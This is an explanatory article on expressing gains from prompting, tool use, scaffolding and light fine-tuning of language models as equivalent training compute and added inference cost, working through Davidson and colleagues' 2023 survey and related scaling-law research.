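# Measuring Elicitation Gains as Training-Compute Equivalents and Inference Costs

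## What do training a model, prompting it and running it cost?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that a developer sets during pre-training, a long and expensive run over a large body of text. How well the trained model does a task also depends on what people put in the prompt, whether the model writes out its working, how many attempts it gets, and which tools it can call. An elicitation gain is an improvement in performance that comes from changing how someone prompts, equips, runs or lightly fine-tunes a trained model.

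An elicitation gain can be measured by how much training compute it is worth and by how much computation it adds when the model runs. The first measure, called the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which the developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. A prompt that took an afternoon to write may multiply the computation needed for every answer, so people disagree over whether "low-compute" is a fair name for these techniques. Both measures require a way of counting computation.

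### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the counts that the field still uses for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. To process one token, the model uses each of its N parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about 2N FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total is about 6N FLOP for every token of training text:

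- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, spent once
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed, spent at every use

OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). Its training compute, estimated as six times the product of these two numbers, is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Processing one token with the trained model takes two FLOP per parameter, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so a 500-token answer takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

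The two formulas imply that a model's inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For GPT-3 that means 900 billion tokens, or 1.8 billion answers of 500 tokens each (ignoring the prompts). A single use therefore takes negligible compute compared with training, but Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) write in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, that the total over a model's lifetime often greatly exceeds its training compute.

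The formulas are approximations, and they are less accurate for some of the techniques below. They leave out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text, and Kaplan and colleagues give a separate term for it. At GPT-3's maximum length of 2,048 tokens, the term adds about 1.4 per cent. For a model of the same shape working on 100,000 tokens, it would add about two-thirds, so "2 × parameters" understates the compute used by agents with long histories. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N has to mean the parameters active for each token, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) explains.

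Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, uses both formulas. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the answers, another to run a reference model over them, and the usual training compute for the update. If the models are the same size, the total is about 10 FLOP per parameter for each sampled token.

### What more training buys

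Researchers measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A model's score is usually the share of problems it gets right. For example, GSM8K contains math word problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks whose solutions can be checked by automatic tests.

Researchers can express a better score as an equivalent amount of training compute because models trained with more compute tend to score higher, by amounts that researchers can forecast. Kaplan and colleagues first found this pattern in the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss fell as a power of training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11 per cent, provided the developer divided the compute well between model size and data.

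*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmark scores can be forecast from training compute, although they are less regular than loss and many researchers have thought them too noisy to predict. The team, at Apple, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, tested them on twelve benchmarks, and fitted the formula −log Q = A / C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula can produce an S-curve, in which scores rise slowly, then quickly, then flatten as they near the top. After fitting it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the team predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of two percentage points and an error of nearly six on GSM8K.

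Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a similar pattern by a different method, collecting the scores of thousands of existing models. They drew a curve near the top of the range at each level of pre-training compute to show the score a developer can attain with good practice after pre-training. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems. The mathematics curve also rose over time, so later models could reach higher scores with the same compute. Among raw pre-trained models, those trained with more compute often scored lower.

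That last finding matters when reading an equivalent amount of compute off a curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks improve steadily with scale, some plateau and a few get worse. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, for the models and benchmark it tested, forecasts held up when the models used to make them were trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, and became unreliable below that. The relation seems solid enough for comparisons within one family of models over a modest range, but it doesn't hold for every benchmark.

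### The techniques

The simplest way to use a model is zero-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains only an instruction and the question. Few-shot prompting adds solved examples before the question. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, without changing its parameters, and its score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA rose from 64.3 per cent with no examples to 71.2 per cent.

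Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, either by including worked reasoning in the examples in the prompt or by telling the model to think step by step. The model can then use each written step when it produces the next. This helps most with problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic.

A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, samples several answers, each with its own reasoning, and submits the most common final result. If fifty samples end in "5" and twenty in "4", the system submits "5". Best-of-n sampling with a verifier draws n answers, uses a scoring model (the verifier) to rate them, and submits the highest-rated one. Where answers can be checked easily and reliably, as with program tests, researchers often report pass@k instead, the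 share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

Tool use connects the model to something external, such as a calculator, search engine or web browser. The model writes a request, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the model's text. A scaffold is a larger program around the model that organizes its steps, memory and tool calls, and sometimes several copies of it. AutoGPT, an early example from 2023, had GPT-4 generate, rank, store and carry out sub-tasks in a loop.

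Fine-tuning is further training after pre-training, usually on far less data. The other techniques often require some light fine-tuning, to train the verifier or teach the model when to call a tool. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys all these kinds of techniques under the name "post-training enhancements". This term is broader than "elicitation" because it covers any technique applied after the initial training, including substantial fine-tuning on new data.

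### One-time compute, compute per use, and labour

Fine-tuning uses compute once, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. Prompting needs no training compute. Running the model takes separate compute each time someone uses the technique.

Suppose one technique requires fine-tuning GPT-3 with 1 per cent of its training compute, about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and leaves its answers the same length. Another requires no fine-tuning but lengthens each answer from 50 tokens to 500. Each longer answer takes an extra 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the second technique uses more additional compute than the first after about 20 million answers, and as much as GPT-3's training after 2 billion. A company serving the public will produce that many answers, but someone who only wants to demonstrate once that a model can do a task never will. Davidson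 and colleagues accordingly say that the cost that matters depends on the use.

FLOP counts leave out human labour. Researchers have to find a technique, engineers have to build it, and sometimes many people have to produce data for it. Davidson and colleagues left this labour out of their estimates, but one of their cases shows how large it can be. To train a verifier for mathematics, people labelled 800,000 individual steps of reasoning as right or wrong. The fine-tuning took about 0.001 per cent of the pre-training compute, but the labelling would have taken more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step.

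### Tokens, FLOP, money and waiting time

The cost of a use has no single natural unit. Researchers count tokens because any system can report them. FLOP measure the work itself, buyers care about money, and a person at a keyboard cares about the wait. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, quotes 2024 figures for one provider's service of two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. From these and the inference formula one can price the same 1,000 tokens of output in each unit:

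| Cost of 1,000 output tokens | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 8.8 |
| Price | $0.0002 | $0.0009 | 4.5 |
| Waiting time | 2.5 s | 6.7 s | 2.7 |

Token counts can also be misleading when a technique uses models of different sizes. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) generated answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and scored them with a 7-billion-parameter verifier. Their token count includes only the generated text, but by the formula, scoring an answer takes between four and five times as many FLOP as generating it.

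Monetary cost is not proportional to FLOP, because chips spend much of their time moving data. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes how a model processes its whole prompt in one parallel pass but writes its answer one token at a time, running the full model for each one. Input and output tokens take about the same arithmetic, but the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again for every step of output. Servers therefore process requests in batches, so that many requests share each fetch.

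In Erdil's simplest model, with short texts and one chip, each step takes as long as fetching the parameters or doing the arithmetic, whichever is slower. For example, a chip might read 3 × 10¹² bytes and perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and run a model of 8 billion parameters stored in two bytes each. Fetching the parameters would take about 5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one request would take 0.016 milliseconds. The chip could therefore serve about 330 requests in the time it takes to serve one, so a token for a lone user takes about 330 times as much chip time as a token in a full batch, for the same FLOP. Batching saves less chip time when texts are long, because each request has its own record of earlier tokens, which the chip must reread at every step and can't share between requests.

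Suppose a question has 50 tokens and its answer has 10. Adding 1,500 tokens of solved examples to the prompt raises the total from 60 to 1,560, so the inference multiplier, the factor by which a technique raises the inference compute of one answer, is 26. The wait grows by much less because the added tokens are all input, which the model processes in parallel.

Techniques that generate the same number of tokens can differ in waiting time, depending on how much of the work can run in parallel. Voting over ten sampled answers and writing a chain of thought ten times as long both generate ten times the tokens, for roughly ten times the FLOP. The ten answers can be generated in parallel, and Huang and colleagues observe that waiting time grows only modestly with the number of samples, but the long chain has to be generated in sequence. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) measures waiting as the number of tokens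 on the longest thread, which is one full answer for the vote and the entire chain for the long chain of thought. Beam search falls in between because it extends several partial solutions in parallel but has to synchronize them at each step to keep the best-scored ones. Huang and colleagues chose among such methods by subtracting separate penalties for tokens and time from the expected accuracy, and they let the user set the size of each penalty.

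## How is a gain converted into an equivalent amount of training compute?

Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, for one enhancement on one benchmark at one level of training compute. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a plain model, meaning one without the enhancement, trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C and given the enhancement.
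3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a plain model would reach p*.
4. Divide to get CEG = C′ / C.

The first two steps are ordinary testing. The third is harder, because usually nobody has trained a plain model that scores exactly p*.

The definition assumes that developers use training compute efficiently, so that C is the least compute that yields the score p. A wasteful baseline inflates the ratio. For example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. But AlexNet had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30.

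The definition also assumes that the extra compute in step 3 is used for further general pre-training, not for training on data chosen for the task. C excludes any compute used for fine-tuning for the enhancement.

### Why training compute is the unit

Five points on one benchmark may represent a much bigger improvement than five points on another, and some benchmarks measure how well a model predicts text instead of using points. Davidson and colleagues chose training compute as the common unit because it is a good proxy for a model's general capability.

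An earlier form of this idea appears in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023), which studied how game-playing models improve with scale. Game scores rise unevenly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a model needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. The paper therefore used compute as the score. It defined a model's "intrinsic performance" as the minimum compute required to train a model of any size in a given family to the same game score, where a family is a set of models trained in a uniform way at different sizes. On this scale, the uneven learning curves became regular enough to fit with a power law.

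Within the plain family, a plain model trained efficiently with compute C has an intrinsic performance of C, and the enhanced model has one of C′. The CEG is C′/C, so it is always relative to a family of models. The same prompt could have a CEG of 3 in a family that improves quickly at a task with scale and 30 in a family that improves slowly. A CEG of 5 on one benchmark also does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training, which would usually help with many other tasks too.

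### Three ways to estimate it

Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that introduced each technique and ran no experiments themselves. These papers typically tested only a few model sizes, so the researchers looked for pairs of a smaller model with the technique and a larger one without it, with the same architecture and training method where possible.

In an invented example, a developer has trained three plain models with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, which score 30, 42 and 54 per cent. With an enhancement, the smallest model scores 45 per cent.

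**Lower bound.** The smallest model with the enhancement beats the plain model that had ten times its training compute, 45 to 42. A plain model would therefore need more than 10²³ FLOP to reach 45 per cent, so the CEG is greater than 10. This inference assumes only that scores rise with compute. But the bound depends on which models exist. With these three, the method can return only "more than 10" or "more than 100". When several pairs qualify, the survey normally keeps the highest bound.

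**Near tie.** Suppose the enhanced model had scored 41 instead. It would fall one point short of the 10²³ model, a small gap compared with the 24 points between the smallest and largest plain models. In such cases the survey uses the ratio of training compute, here 10, as a rough point estimate. The true figure would be slightly lower.

**Fitted curve.** If papers report plain scores for at least three levels of compute, and a simple curve P = f(C) fits them well, one can read C′ off the curve. The formula is

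CEG = f⁻¹(p*) / C

where f⁻¹(p*) is the compute at which the curve reaches p*. The plain scores in the example rise by 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so f(C) = 30 + 12 log₁₀(C / 10²²). Setting this equal to 45 gives log₁₀(C / 10²²) = 15/12 = 1.25, so C′ is about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP and the CEG is about 18. The lower bound of 10 was correct but well short.

When the baseline's score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, as it does here, the CEG in orders of magnitude is the points gained divided by the points that a tenfold increase in training compute adds. A large CEG can therefore come from a big improvement or from a baseline whose score rises slowly with compute.

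### A shortcut from two scores

The survey applied a version of the fitted curve to a technique that improves the verifiers used in best-of-n sampling. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways to train a verifier for mathematics. In outcome supervision, the verifier learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct, usually from an automatic check of the final answer. In process supervision, it learns to judge each step of the reasoning. The paper measured how often each verifier picked a correct solution from many samples, using problems from MATH, a benchmark of school mathematics problems harder than GSM8K.

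They did this with models based on GPT-4 and again with small models pre-trained using roughly 200 times less compute. Among the small models, process supervision scored about 8 points higher than the best form of outcome supervision, which reached 52 per cent. The next larger outcome-supervised model available for comparison was the GPT-4 version, which scored 72 per cent.

Davidson and colleagues reasoned that 200 times the compute had bought 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are worth 8/20 of that distance on the logarithmic scale:

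CEG ≈ 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Each additional point requires about 30 per cent more compute (200^(1/20) ≈ 1.3), and eight such increases compound to a factor of about 8. The plain system in this comparison already has a verifier, so this factor measures only the gain from switching to process supervision.

This estimate has two weaknesses. First, it relies on a straight line through only two scores, which can't show whether the relation is linear. The survey's own rule for fitted curves requires three scales. Second, the 20-point gap between the small and large verifiers reflects differences in training labels as well as compute. The large outcome-supervised verifier learned from checks of final answers. The best small one learned from labels supplied by the large process-supervised verifier, and Lightman and colleagues found these labels noticeably more effective. With matching labels, the gap would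 probably have been wider, which would make the CEG somewhat lower than 8.

### Where the straight line fails

The method failed more clearly on Minerva, Google's family of language models for mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) further trained three sizes of PaLM, Google's general language model, on web pages and papers with their mathematical notation preserved. They also tried majority voting, with up to 256 samples per problem. The table gives the relevant scores and, below them, the CEGs that Davidson and colleagues obtained with a log-linear curve. OCWCourses contains undergraduate science problems from MIT course materials, and MMLU-STEM contains multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics.

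| | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 4.1% | 22.0% |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4% | 5.9% | 33.0% | 39.1% |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8% | 7.1% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 7.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Minerva 8B with voting | 25.4% | 12.5% | 28.4% | 43.4% |
| CEG of fine-tuning | 1,700 | 67 | 5 | 5 |
| CEG of fine-tuning and voting | 1,200,000 | 2,400 | 6 | 12 |

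The simpler methods give sensible estimates. On MATH and OCWCourses, the smallest Minerva beats the largest PaLM, which took about 67 times as much compute to train, so the CEG of fine-tuning is more than 67. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, the middle-sized Minerva scores 52.4 and 53.9 per cent, slightly below the largest PaLM, which took about nine times as much compute to train. The CEG is therefore a little below 9, which is consistent with the fitted value of 5.

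For MATH, however, the fitted curve gives 1,700 for fine-tuning and 1,200,000 with voting added. Davidson and colleagues write that some of these estimates seem "implausibly high", and suspect that the log-linear curve doesn't describe how the scores scale. If the larger figure were right, PaLM 8B would have needed about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to solve a quarter of the problems, more than 2,000 times the common estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

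These numbers follow from the scores reported by Lewkowycz and colleagues. PaLM's score on MATH rose by 7.3 points over a 67-fold increase in compute, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase. Minerva 8B scored 12.6 points higher than PaLM 8B, so on a linear extrapolation PaLM 8B would need about three tenfold increases in compute to match it. With voting, the gain is 23.9 points, which would take about six. On GSM8K, fine-tuning improved the same model by a similar amount, 12.1 points, but PaLM's score rose by 29 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The GSM8K gain is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 2 to 3, compared with 1,700 for the MATH gain.

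The line also has to be extrapolated far beyond the data. A CEG of 1,200,000 corresponds to about 18,000 times the training compute of the largest PaLM, and the curve's shape at that scale is unknown. PaLM's MATH scores were already speeding up, with a gain of 2.9 points between the first two sizes and 4.4 between the next two, as one would expect near the bottom of an S-curve. Fitting the S-curve formula that Krajewski and colleagues used for benchmark scores to the same three PaLM results gives CEGs of about 300 and 4,400, instead of the line's 1,700 and 1,200,000. Both curves pass within half a point of all three scores, so we can't tell from the data which is right. The lower bound of 67 doesn't depend on a fitted curve and is the safest of these figures for MATH.

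### Compute added and compute saved

So far, a gain has been measured by how much more training a plain model would need to match an enhanced one. One can also measure it by how much less training an enhanced model would need to match a plain one. Davidson and colleagues call this equally valid, and the AlexNet comparison used it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also uses it, writing the CEG as a function f(C) such that the improved method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C.

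The two definitions agree if an enhancement is worth the same factor at every scale. Otherwise they don't. Suppose that the enhancement in the invented example helps larger models more, so that enhanced scores rise by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute while plain scores rise by 12:

| Training compute | Plain score | Enhanced score | Compute added | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
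| 10²² FLOP | 30% | 45% | 18× | 10× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 42% | 60% | 32× | 16× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 54% | 75% | 56× | 25× |

At 10²² FLOP, a plain model scores 30 per cent and an enhanced model scores 45 per cent. The plain model would need 18 times the compute to reach 45 per cent, while the enhanced model would need only a tenth of the compute to score 30 per cent. The survey's definition uses the first comparison and divides the 15-point gap by the slope of the plain line (15/12 = 1.25 orders of magnitude). The alternative uses the second and divides the gap by the slope of the enhanced line (15/15 = 1 order of magnitude). The survey's definition therefore gives the larger number whenever an enhancement helps bigger models more, which Davidson and colleagues say is typical of chain-of-thought prompting.

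A lower bound from a pair of models holds under both definitions. If an enhanced model beats a plain one trained with 67 times as much compute, a plain model would need more than 67 times the smaller model's compute to match its enhanced score. An enhanced model would need less than 1/67 of the larger model's compute to match that model's plain score. The definitions differ more when plain models stop improving. If their scores level off below p*, no amount of training will reach it, so the survey's CEG is undefined, but the compute saved is still defined as long as small models can use the enhancement.

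Most research on how often gains vary with scale has looked at training methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which takes the CEG from the survey and applies it only to such methods, calls an advance compute-independent if it brings a similar improvement at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it doesn't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same distinction with a line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute. An advance that shifts the whole line is worth the same at every scale, while one that changes its slope can be worth much more at large scales. The paper's main estimates assume a shift, and it leaves measuring any change in slope to future work.

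Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain that grows with scale. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture that transformers replaced, with at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Most of the other changes they tested brought gains that stayed about the same across scales. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 relative to the LSTM. But when they varied the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. Estimates from fitted curves are therefore fragile here too, even though these curves rest on many more measurements than PaLM's three.

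*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes the work of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive evidence against treating better algorithms as a single multiplier on training compute, as forecasters often do. It also suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large scales because they were scaling up at the time. Gundlach and colleagues did not study scaffolding or other agent techniques, and say only that these could depend on scale too. The CEG of an elicitation technique measured on a small model may therefore not hold for a large one.

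## How large were the gains in the 2023 survey, and what did they cost?

Davidson and colleagues applied these methods to results other researchers had published between 2020 and 2023, mostly for GPT-3, PaLM and models of that generation. They found that most techniques raised scores on a suitable benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. Inference costs varied far more, from no increase to a 200-fold increase.

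The table lists the main techniques in the survey's five groups. "Over" marks a lower bound. The one-time cost is fine-tuning compute as a share of pre-training compute.

| Group | Technique | CEG | One-time cost | Inference multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on three kinds of task, none in translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Tools | WebGPT | over 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Tools | RETRO retrieval | 43 on one dataset, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
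| Prompting | Few-shot prompting | over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 elsewhere | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | about 9 on several benchmarks, over 67 on one | 0 | up to 10 |
| Scaffolding | Tree of Thoughts | no estimate | 0 | 100 |
| Scaffolding | LATS agent | over 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Choosing a solution | Verifier with 100 samples | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Choosing a solution | Process-supervised verifier | about 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
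| Choosing a solution | AlphaCode's selection methods | about 6 | 0.45% | under 2 |
| Data | Minerva's fine-tuning | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| Data | Minerva's fine-tuning with voting | over 6 in science, over 2,000 in mathematics | 10% | over 16 in science, over 64 in mathematics |
| Data | Learning from a larger model | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Data | Self-written coding puzzles | over 22 | 0.04% | 1 |
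| Data | InstructGPT | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

All fourteen entries with a CEG reach at least 5 on some benchmark, and nine exceed 20, but these results come from favourable benchmarks. The largest figure is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, and is based on how often human judges preferred its answers. Davidson and colleagues call this measure overly optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model to give answers that people prefer. InstructGPT gained nothing on many ordinary language benchmarks.

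### Solved examples and chains of thought

GPT-3 suits this kind of estimate because OpenAI trained all sizes of the model on the same number of tokens. Training compute is therefore proportional to the number of parameters, and the ratio of two model sizes gives the CEG directly.

On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored higher with solved examples in its prompt than the 175-billion-parameter model did without any, so few-shot prompting had a CEG of over 26. The CEG was only about 2 on PhysicalQA, which tests common sense about the physical world, and on CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage. On these two, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with a full set of examples beat a model only twice its size, which had one example on PhysicalQA and none on CoQA.

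Small models benefit less, and examples in the prompt can even lower their scores. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, few-shot prompting cut the 125-million-parameter GPT-3's score from 42.7 to 22.0 per cent but raised the largest model's from 76.2 to 86.4 per cent.

The survey puts the inference multiplier between 5 and 50, depending on the task. The extra computation comes from the longer prompt. If each solved example is as long as the question and its answer, the 32 examples that OpenAI used for SuperGLUE multiply the number of tokens by 33. The 6.7-billion-parameter model would then need about a quarter more FLOP per question than the largest model without examples. But on SuperGLUE, the smaller model needed only one example to outperform the larger one, which would roughly double the number of tokens. Reaching the bound of 26 therefore took much less extra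 computation than the multiplier in the table suggests.

Chain-of-thought prompting adds written reasoning to the examples in a few-shot prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the reasoning for eight example problems and used the same eight for four of their five benchmarks of math word problems. Their baseline prompt gave examples with only the answers, so they measured the gain over few-shot prompting. On GSM8K, the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models more than doubled, and the largest PaLM beat the previous record, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, scores rose very little or fell.

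Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEGs from the three sizes of PaLM, which Google had trained on the same 780 billion tokens:

- On GSM8K, reasoning in the prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter model by more than an increase to 540 billion parameters would have, for a CEG of about 9. They found a similar value on MAWPS, another set of math word problems, and smaller gains on the other mathematics benchmarks.
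- On a test of judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, the CEG was also 9. On other commonsense benchmarks it was smaller.
- On a task of joining the last letters of several words, the technique improved the 8-billion-parameter model by more than an increase to 540 billion would have. This gives a CEG of over 67. When the test inputs differed in kind from the examples in the prompt, the bound fell to 9.

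Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than with ordinary examples. This threshold can't be sharp or apply to every task, because the survey's compute-equivalent gains come from PaLM models with 62 and 8 billion parameters.

The inference multiplier of "up to 10" comes from the example prompts, in which the written reasoning is up to ten times longer than the answer. It therefore applies only to the text the model writes. Suppose a question has 50 tokens and the reasoning lengthens the answer from 10 tokens to 100. The wait for the answer grows about tenfold, but the total token count grows only from 60 to 150, a factor of 2.5. If each solved example in the prompt lengthens in the same way, the factor stays at 2.5 however many examples there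 are.

To test whether the model does better simply because it computes for longer, Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, with one dot for each character in the equation that solves the problem. Scores stayed about the same as the baseline. The test isn't conclusive, because such an equation is usually much shorter than a written explanation, so the dots added less computation than a chain of thought does. Scores also stayed near the baseline when the reasoning came after the answer, which suggests that the model has to produce the steps first to use them. The steps were also mostly sound, with faulty reasoning behind only two of 50 correct answers from one 137-billion-parameter model.

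### Tools and retrieval

Toolformer is a model with about 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. It beat the largest GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute, on factual knowledge, mathematics and questions involving time. On question answering, it beat a 66-billion-parameter model that used about seven times as much. It didn't improve significantly at translation, even though it could call a translation system. The CEG thus ranges from 1, meaning no gain, to over 20 across tasks in a single paper.

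These comparisons are weaker than the ones within the GPT-3 and PaLM families. Toolformer is based on GPT-J, which comes from a different family than the larger models in the comparison, so part of its lead may come from architecture or training data rather than tools. Davidson and colleagues list Toolformer as one of two cases with this problem.

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that looks up answers with a web browser. OpenAI fine-tuned it on 6,209 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions that need a long explanation. The demonstrations contained 10 to 25 million tokens, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the tokens used to pre-train GPT-3. The figure of 13 in the table measures the value of more demonstrations, not the benefit of having a browser. It comes from comparing versions of WebGPT, where fine-tuning on eight times as many demonstrations helped more than going from 13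 to 175 billion parameters.

The survey compares WebGPT with plain GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Giving a 760-million-parameter model both a browser and best-of-n sampling improved its performance more than scaling it up to 175 billion parameters, which implies a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of over 220. The survey doesn't separate the browser's contribution from that of the sampling, which also multiplies inference compute.

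As a model predicts a passage, RETRO searches a database of text for the most similar passages and lets the model use them. Its developers added this mechanism to trained models by fine-tuning them on 3 per cent of their original training data. The mechanism adds less than 10 per cent to the number of parameters, so fine-tuning takes less than 3.3 per cent of the pre-training compute, and each answer takes less than 10 per cent more inference compute. Neither figure includes the compute for searching the database, which the survey ignores because it is spread over many tokens.

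The benefit of retrieval depended heavily on the text:

| Dataset | Smaller model with retrieval | Larger plain model that it beat | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 172 million parameters | 1.5 billion | 8 |
| C4 (web pages) | 425 million | 7.5 billion | 17 |
| Wikitext103 (Wikipedia articles) | 172 million | 7.5 billion | 43 |
| Curation Corpus | almost no improvement | – | – |
| LAMBADA | almost no improvement | – | – |

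### Which techniques make each answer more expensive

Davidson and colleagues write in their summary of the survey that most of the techniques leave the cost of inference unchanged. Nine of the fifteen entries in the first table do have a cost multiplier below 2, but two of these, process-supervised verification and AlphaCode's selection methods, have low multipliers only because the systems they improve were already expensive.

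A process-supervised verifier takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but both have to choose from many sampled solutions. In the entry for the ordinary verifier, the model writes 100 solutions and the verifier scores each of them, which takes 200 times the inference compute of answering once. A process-supervised verifier that chose from 100 solutions would have about the same multiplier.

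AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, writes 1,000 or more candidate programs for each problem, discards those that fail the example tests, and submits ten of the rest. The survey measured improvements to this procedure, such as grouping programs that behave alike and submitting one from each of the ten largest groups. These improvements less than double the inference compute of a system that already writes a thousand programs. Compared with a system that writes one program, inference compute would be over 1,000 times higher.

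The other seven entries are the three tools and four data techniques that rely on fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number, so each token takes as much compute as before. For example, researchers had models write coding puzzles and solutions, checked the solutions automatically, and fine-tuned the models on the correct ones. This improved a 125-million-parameter model more than replacing it with one 22 times larger. Both models had 100 attempts at each problem, but Davidson and colleagues note that the CEG is significantly higher when each has only ten, so the gain doesn't depend on many attempts.

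A multiplier of 1 is also correct only if the model processes the same number of tokens as before, which is doubtful for two of the seven. WebGPT has to process the web pages it opens as well as the question. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, learned from detailed explanations and chains of reasoning written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it probably writes longer answers than it did before. Orca's CEG of about 10 is also uncertain. The estimate is based on Orca roughly matching ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's training compute isn't public, so the survey used the middle of a range from 4 to 24 times Orca's.

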